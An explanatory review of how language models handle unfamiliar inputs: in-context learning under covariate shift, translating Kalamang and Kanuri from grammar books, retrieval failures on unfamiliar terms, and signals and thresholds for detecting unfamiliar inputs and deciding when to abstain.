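In ordinary text, it is hard to change the inputs without also changing the task. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this by training a small transformer, the design behind most language models, on numbers. Each prompt is a series of solved examples followed by a query:

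x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_k, y_k, x_query.

Each x is a list of 20 random numbers, and y is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by a hidden weight. The weights stay the same within a prompt but change between prompts, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

With 40 examples, the model's average error was 0.0006, on a scale where always answering zero would give an error of 1. Reusing the most suitable weights from training would have given an error of about 0.2, so the model must have learned a general method. It came close to least squares, the standard statistical method, which makes no error here once it has 20 examples.

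Garg and colleagues then multiplied all the inputs in a prompt by a constant. This is a pure covariate shift, because the rule connecting x to y stays the same. These are the errors with 40 examples:

| Inputs multiplied by | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model performed fairly well when the inputs were halved or doubled but badly with larger changes. Multiplying the hidden weights by 3 instead raised the error only to 0.028, so changing the rule reduced accuracy much less than changing the inputs.

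Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, explain how this can happen by analysing a simplified transformer with one layer. If x is a single number and the prompts are long, the trained model's prediction is approximately

query × (average of x·y in the prompt) / (average of x² in training).

The model divides the average of x·y in the prompt by the average of x² from training, whereas least squares divides it by the average of x² in the prompt. Suppose the rule is y = 2x and x² averaged 1 in training. On a familiar prompt, x·y averages 2, so the model correctly predicts twice the query. If every input is three times as large, x² averages 9 and x·y averages 18. The model then predicts 18 times the query, which is nine times too much. More examples don't help, because they only bring the average of x·y closer to 18.

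In general, multiplying the inputs by c makes the prediction c² times too large. With enough examples, the same model can handle new rules, noisy answers and a query from a different distribution than the examples.

Training on inputs of varying sizes did not fix the one-layer model. In one case, its average prediction was a third of the correct value. Larger GPT-2-style models did better, especially after varied training, but did not match least squares at the most extreme scale. Their errors also jumped when a prompt contained more examples than any training prompt.

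These numbers don't apply to large language models, partly because words have no scale that could be tripled. Mao and colleagues point out that researchers have to train the regression models from scratch on this kind of prompt, and that most of these models have fewer than six layers. Garg and colleagues say it is still an open question how far large language models learn in this way.

Examples in a prompt can teach a model a rule for that prompt without correcting an assumption stored in its weights. For instance, a model might copy the format of ten solved hospital notes perfectly and still interpret "MS" according to how often each meaning appears on the web.

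### Learning Kalamang from one book

Kalamang is a Papuan language with almost no web presence, according to *Cartridges* (2025). Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used it to test whether a model could learn to translate a language from reference material in the prompt. Their benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, supplies a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and 375 Kalamang-English sentence pairs. The grammar contains more than 1,000 translated examples, so the test is not zero-shot.

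They scored translations out of 100 with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters with those in a reference translation. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, give these scores for translating English into Kalamang:

| Translator | chrF |
|---|---|
| Tanzer and colleagues' system, with material selected to fit the prompt | 45.8 |
| Human linguist working from the reference material | 57.0 |
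| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole grammar in its prompt | 59.1 |

Gemini's lead of 2.1 points is too small to show that it was better than the linguist, because the standard deviation of the score was about 3 points when Shaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) also object that each test set has only 50 short, easy sentences, that the linguist may have learned from these sentences while working through them, and that chrF ignores word order.

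### Explanations or examples?

A good score with a grammar book doesn't show that the model learned from the grammatical explanations. Aycock and colleagues separated the explanations from the translated examples, which make up less than a fifth of the text. They then gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations with chrF++, which does take word order into account:

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
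|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five retrieved examples per word | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The same without the explanations | 40.7 | 46.6 |

For translation into Kalamang, the examples alone provided about 85% of the whole book's gain, and for translation into English, all of it. The explanations seemed to add 3.6 points when translating into Kalamang. But Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The explanations contain Kalamang words too, so they may have helped mainly by supplying vocabulary. When the researchers arranged the book's examples more clearly and added word-by-word glosses, the 3.6-point gap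 shrank to 0.7 points. They compared too few prompts to rule out a small benefit from the explanations themselves.

Grammatical information was slightly more useful for a task about grammar. When Gemini had to label the meaningful parts of Kalamang words, it got 45.4% right with the book's examples and 46.1% with the examples plus a list of the language's grammatical features. It got only 40.1% right with the whole book.

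GPT-4.1 gave similar results on translation a year later. Shaw and colleagues report that it scored 17.4 chrF when translating into Kalamang with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. Adding the grammar to the sentences raised the score by 1.5 points, about half a standard deviation.

### A harder test in Kanuri

Shaw and colleagues also tested Kanuri, a Central African language with about 9.7 million speakers but little digital text. They wrote one set of English sentences on general subjects and another on health and humanitarian aid. The reference material was a dictionary, a glossary of humanitarian terms, and a 373-page grammar with about 2,000 translated examples.

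On general sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 with no material, 17.7 with the dictionary and whole grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the grammar's examples. A linguist with the grammar and dictionary scored 19.3. The limitations of grammars may therefore partly explain why the model didn't benefit more from this one, although the comparison involves only one person and 102 sentences.

These scores are far below GPT-4.1's 58 in Kalamang. Scores reached 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri textbook, which suggests that easy test sentences make in-context learning look more powerful than it is.

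Native speakers' judgements were also much less favourable than the Kalamang scores might suggest. Kanuri speakers took GPT-4.1's and a native speaker's translations of the humanitarian sentences and translated them back into English, and an English speaker chose which was closer to the original. GPT-4.1's version won only about 18% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. (Shaw and colleagues double this figure to 35%, so that 100% means a tie.) One original sentence advised people to stay away from anyone shouting in public. The model's translation came back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

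The glossary may have helped with specialist vocabulary. With reference material, the score rose by 8.4 points on humanitarian sentences and 5.6 on general ones, even though the grammar covered less of the humanitarian vocabulary. Shaw and colleagues suggest the model benefited from whole phrases in the glossary and from sentences that contained several glossary terms. They didn't test the glossary alone, so this is a guess.

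### Which material helps with mild and severe shift?

Aycock and colleagues repeated their test with Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini already partly knew. This table gives the change in score when translating from English, compared with a prompt that had no reference material:

| Added to the prompt | Nepali | Guarani | Kalamang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grammar book | +0.1 | −4.4 | +23.4 |
| Examples from the book | 0.0 | −0.8 | +19.8 |
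| Five retrieved examples per word | +0.7 | +2.6 | +27.9 |

The material made a large difference in Kalamang and little or none in Nepali. In Guarani, including the whole book made translations worse, perhaps because a long prompt makes the useful parts harder to find. The books and test sentences differ between languages, so the model's familiarity with each language doesn't explain all of this contrast. The retrieved examples for Nepali and Guarani came from the same collection as the test sentences, which may have given them an advantage over the books.

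Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, measured what a dictionary, example sentences and grammar passages each contributed. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use this material, then tested it on Kalamang and on two varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language. The model had trained on other varieties of Romansh, so these two were a milder shift. Each row shows the chrF score when both training and testing left out one kind of material:

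| Material left out | Romansh into German | Kalamang into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 38.4 |
| Grammar passages | 47.7 | 38.2 |
| Example sentences | 46.7 | 29.3 |
| Dictionary entries | 40.8 | 31.5 |
| All three | 37.7 | 19.7 |

The dictionary added about 7 points in both Kalamang and Romansh. Example sentences added 9 points in Kalamang but only about 1 in Romansh, probably because the model had already learned how Romansh sentences work from the related varieties. A glossary may therefore be enough when only the vocabulary is unfamiliar, while a completely new language also needs examples. The grammar row is weak evidence about Romansh, because the researchers had grammars for only two of the varieties used in training.

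The value of more examples also depends on the task. Min and colleagues found that scores on familiar tasks improved little beyond eight examples. But in Kalamang translation, adding 400 sentence pairs to the book's examples and the word list raised scores by 6.0 points for translation into Kalamang and 11.9 for translation into English. A few examples can show the model which familiar task to do, but each new Kalamang sentence may contain words that the model has not yet seen.

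Choosing relevant examples can matter more than having many. For translation into Kalamang, a prompt of about 800 tokens with five retrieved examples per word scored 38.9, while a 15,600-token prompt with the full set of sentence pairs from the book scored 26.6. Relevance isn't always enough, though. In the esoteric programming languages, three solved problems added only 0.8 points, while working helper code was much more useful to two of the three agents that received it.

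The evidence for longer reasoning is weaker. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Manchu, found that retrieved grammar passages helped little. According to Šnajdr and colleagues, the same study found that dictionaries were more useful and that step-by-step reasoning had no noticeable benefit. Reasoning may still help a model apply a dictionary entry, as it helped GPT-4 decode rare ciphers.

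None of the tests with reference material used a leading reasoning model from 2026. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before answering, and Šnajdr and colleagues' models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters. A stronger reasoning model might get more from a grammar than these models did.

### When the unfamiliar word is in the query

Few people have time to write a glossary for every prompt, so many systems use retrieval. A program uses the user's query to search a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Keyword search looks for the same words. Embedding search compares learned representations of the text, so it can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction".

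Keyword search and embedding search can both fail on an unfamiliar term. Suppose a doctor asks about Lopressor and the hospital's guideline calls the drug metoprolol. A keyword search for "Lopressor" won't find the guideline. An embedding search will find it only if the search model has learned that the names refer to the same drug, or if other words in the query are specific enough. Otherwise, it may return a guideline for a different drug, and the language model may then give a confident answer based on the wrong document.

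A rare word helps keyword search if the right document contains it, because few other documents will. Šnajdr and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that comparing spellings worked better than comparing embeddings. They used the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of letters that appears in the same order in both words, with gaps allowed. In Kalamang, "sor" means fish, and the ending "-at" marks it as the object of a verb. All three letters of "sor" appear in order in "sorat", so the search can find the dictionary entry without any knowledge of Kalamang.

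Spelling doesn't help match two names for the same thing when they look different. "Lopressor", a brand name for metoprolol, shares four letters in the same order with "metoprolol", but also with "lisinopril", a different blood pressure drug.

A more reliable method is to look up the term in a list of alternative names, then search for all of them. Someone has to compile the list, though, and an abbreviation such as "MS" will still have several entries.

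If no document explains the term, retrieval can't repair the prompt. Garg and colleagues tested a similar case by using queries that the examples gave no information about. Their model's output was close to zero, which was the best available guess. A search program usually returns its closest matches even when none is relevant, so the language model may receive several pages that never mention the term.

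## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

A system needs some signal that an input may cause trouble before it can look up a term, ask the user about it or decline to answer. Researchers mostly use two signals that measure how unusual the text is (perplexity and the distance between internal representations) and two that concern the answer (disagreement among sampled answers and stated confidence). In open models, entity-recognition features and the commit–abstain margin can also serve as signals.

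### Perplexity of the input

For an input of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) ).

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short input probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The perplexity is 4, the same as if every token had been one of four equally likely options. If the third token is instead a rare drug name with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20. But in a 100-token note that otherwise has a perplexity of 4, the same drug name would raise the perplexity only to 4.2, even if the question depended entirely on that name.

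A model can still answer incorrectly when a question has low perplexity. "In what year was the village's first postmaster born?" consists of ordinary words, but the answer may never have appeared in the training data. Very improbable text can also be easy to answer, as with "Wot iz teh capitol ov Frantz?"

A model can translate one language better than another despite having higher perplexity on it. In tests by Sakajo and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B had an average perplexity of 442 on Aranese and 360 on Guarani, but its translations into English scored 16.4 BLEU for Aranese and only 3.9 for Guarani. Olmo 3 7B also had higher perplexity on Aranese than on Jinghpaw (589 against 444) but translated Aranese far better (13.1 BLEU against 2.0). However, the perplexity ranking varies by model, and Aranese had the lowest perplexity of the three languages with Qwen3. A few extreme sentences also inflate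 the Gemma average.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages. Olmo 3 is mainly an English model, yet its perplexity was lower in Japanese (10) than in English (31), probably because the tokeniser splits Japanese into small pieces that are easy to predict from one another. So a threshold chosen for one language is unlikely to suit another.

### Distance from familiar text

A distance score compares the input's internal representation with those of known texts. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged a model's internal states over all the tokens of a text to get one vector, z. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance,

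(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the average vector for the training texts and Σ describes how those vectors vary. In one dimension, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. A relative version subtracts the distance to general web text, so that a text scores high only if it is further from the training domain than from the web at large.

Ren and colleagues trained a summarisation model on BBC articles, then tried to distinguish BBC articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles. The model summarised some CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". The perplexity of its summaries was slightly worse than chance at separating the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.42. The relative distance had an AUROC of 0.83 when computed on the inputs and 0.96 when computed on the summaries.

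They used these scores for selective generation, in which a system shows an output only when it predicts that the output will be good. Perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.26 with human quality ratings on BBC articles but only 0.07 on chat dialogues. Distance had a correlation of only 0.05 on BBC articles but 0.39 across all kinds of text combined. Distance helped identify the kinds of text the model handled badly, while perplexity helped separate good summaries from bad ones within a familiar kind. Adding the two rankings together worked better than either alone at almost every abstention rate.

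Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated much of this benchmark. Output perplexity was again weak for summarisation, with an average AUROC of 0.64, but competitive for translation, at 0.72. They suggest that a text has many good summaries, so a model may be uncertain because it has several good options, whereas a source sentence allows fewer good translations. Results differed between the studies on computing text, where perplexity had an AUROC of 0.34 for Ren and colleagues' translation model and 0.91 for Hofmann and colleagues', although both models had a similar design and learned from the same English–French data. Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 20 times as many steps, which may partly explain the difference.

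Averaging over tokens can hide the one token that matters, as it does in perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues instead learned which tokens to weight most heavily, and raised the average AUROC for summarisation inputs from 0.88 to 0.99. The models tested were mostly small and trained for one task, so "familiar" had a clear meaning. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the word has no clear meaning for a large language model, because its training data is secret, very broad and different at each stage of training.

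Distance can even rank inputs backwards. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, measured the distance of hateful tweets from ordinary ones inside small models. A classifier trained on labelled examples separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.64, but distance calculated from the same features scored 0.44. The average hateful tweet was further from the reference point, but the hateful tweets were more tightly clustered. The average squared distance of a group is

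(distance of its centre)² + (spread around its centre)².

If ordinary tweets have a centre at distance 1 and a spread of 3, the sum of the squares is 10. Hateful tweets with a centre at distance 2 and a spread of 2 get only 8, so they look more normal than the ordinary tweets.

Some apparent successes at detecting unfamiliar inputs came from differences in length. One score detected spam with an AUROC of 0.92, which fell to 0.53 when Saghir compared messages of similar length. Models have probably seen plenty of spam and abuse in pretraining, so these tests measure how much an input differs from a chosen reference group rather than from everything the model has learned.

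### Disagreement among sampled answers

A program can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates

entropy = −(sum of p log p over the groups),

where p is each group's share. If six out of ten answers say that "MS" means multiple sclerosis and four say mitral stenosis, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten say multiple sclerosis, it is zero, even in a heart clinic where all ten are wrong.

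*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases "confidently wrong" and reports many in Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions. A probe trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state gave these answers different scores, and was better than entropy at finding Qwen's errors (AUROC 0.89 against 0.84). For Llama 3.2 3B, entropy was better (0.88 against 0.81). Combining the two usually helped. On biomedical questions, Ministral 8B's error rate stayed well above strict targets when the threshold for answering was based on entropy alone. The probe needs labelled answers for training, and all four models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

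Agreement between sampled answers is still one of the better signals. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and code, using models that included DeepSeek-V3. Deg and EigV, which measure how similar the sampled answers are, did best overall, though the results depended on the task.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to prompt the model for a confidence level with each answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. If a model gives 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, its ECE is 0.20.

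Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four kinds of confidence in 23 open models, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities of the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, then hedged wording such as "probably". Stated percentages were the worst calibrated and tended to be multiples of five. Without answer options, the average token probability had an expected calibration error of 0.54, slightly worse than hedged wording at 0.49.

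Calibration was best in English, though not significantly better than in French. All seven languages have plenty of training text, so the study can't show how a model expresses doubt in a language with little of it, such as Guarani.

### Confidence in unfamiliar languages and domains

A drop in accuracy does less harm if confidence drops with it, because the system then withholds more answers. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested this with 25 "decision models", language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of a fixed set of options, such as whether a request is harmful. They set a confidence threshold at which accepted answers were 95% accurate in English, then applied it to the same questions in 13 other languages:

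| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 95.0% |
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%. Accuracy losses differed widely between models, which the average does not show. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6.

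These figures may be too favourable, since a language model translated about a fifth of the test items. On one reading test, Tamil accuracy was 15.3 points below English with human translations but only 6.2 points below with machine translations. A developer who machine-translates an English test could therefore miss more than half of the gap.

Thresholds also transfer badly between subjects. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. These are the average misses for Llama 3 8B on trivia questions:

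| Signal | Threshold set on trivia | Threshold set on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Similarity of answers (Deg) | 4.1 | 16.9 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 3.5 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 28.0 |

Deg was among the best methods in Ou and colleagues' comparison, so a signal can rank answers well and still need a new threshold for each subject. Sometimes the ranking also gets worse. In image classification, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that abstaining isolated errors less effectively as covariate shift increased.

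### Differences that are missing from the text

Two clinics can write identical notes but mean different things by "MS", and no score based on the text alone can detect that difference. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies how much such missing information can distort an estimate of a model's performance.

They assume that a developer has labelled text from one population and only unlabelled text from another. The developer can apply importance weights to the labelled results to estimate the loss, or average error, on the new population. The weights depend on a numerical representation of each text. Relevant information may be missing because it was never in the text, such as the clinic's specialty, or because the representation lost it. The true loss is then at most

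estimated loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

- σ is the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation.
- ν measures how uneven the importance weights are. It is 1 if the populations look identical.
- C_Y is how much the missing information would improve the prediction of the loss.
- C_D is how much it would change the weights.
- ρ is how strongly those two effects coincide.

Suppose the estimated error rate is 10%, σ is 0.3 and ν is 1.5. If the other three terms multiply to 0.1, the true error rate could be as high as 14.5%. If they multiply to 0.4, it could be as high as 28%.

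The bound depends on two assumptions. First, once the missing information is included, the expected loss for a given case must be the same in both populations. This is the covariate shift assumption. Second, every case that can occur in the new population must also be possible in the old one. A clinic with abbreviations that nobody else uses would violate this assumption.

C_Y, C_D and ρ can't be calculated from the available data. Developers can get a rough idea of them by hiding information they do have and seeing how much the estimate changes, but the information they actually lack may have a different effect.

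Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and on altered versions of them. The weighted estimate was too optimistic on the altered problems, especially those that required different reasoning. Most of the representations they tried showed almost no difference between the original problems and these harder ones, so a monitor that relied on them would not have detected the shift. The missing information was mostly in the text but lost from the representation, so the experiment is weaker evidence about facts outside the text.

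### From a warning to a decision

The easiest first step is to monitor inputs, because it needs no labels. A hospital could track perplexity, distance and length for each department and compare them with earlier months. A change in these scores should prompt a closer look, but it doesn't establish that the model is performing worse. In Seegmiller and Preum's study of user prompts, groups with similar measured shift had very different loss rates.

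False alarms are a problem if a detector flags individual inputs. Researchers often set the detector so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it would wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Even if it caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs, only about 17% of its warnings would be correct.

The second step is to label a small random sample from the new population, including inputs that the monitor didn't flag. If the model answers 59 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model's accuracy is above about 95%. If the model makes one mistake, the hospital needs a larger sample to support the same claim. The hospital can also use the labels to reset the threshold. Du and colleagues aimed for 95% accuracy in each language and reached 93.7% with 50 labelled items, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

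A stricter threshold also withholds correct answers. In Tamil, the English threshold accepted 80% of answers, and tightening it to restore 95% accuracy cut that to 60%. For every 1,000 requests, this change would prevent about 50 errors but send another 200 requests to a person, including 150 that the model had answered correctly. The change is worthwhile if preventing one error is worth more than the work of four reviews.

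The last step is to choose between answering, retrieving a document, asking the user and abstaining. With a correct answer again worth 1 and an abstention 0, suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right. Retrieval would raise that to 95% at a cost of 0.2, and asking the doctor what an abbreviation means would raise it to 99% at a cost of 0.3. The best choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer:

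| Penalty | Answer | Retrieve | Ask | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.80** | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.68 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.00 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0 |
| 99 | −19.00 | −4.20 | −0.30 | **0** |

The probabilities and costs are invented, so a hospital would have to estimate its own. Du and colleagues tested only accepting or withholding an answer, so their results give no figures for retrieving or asking. Since a search can return the wrong document, the labelled test should include the search system doctors will use.
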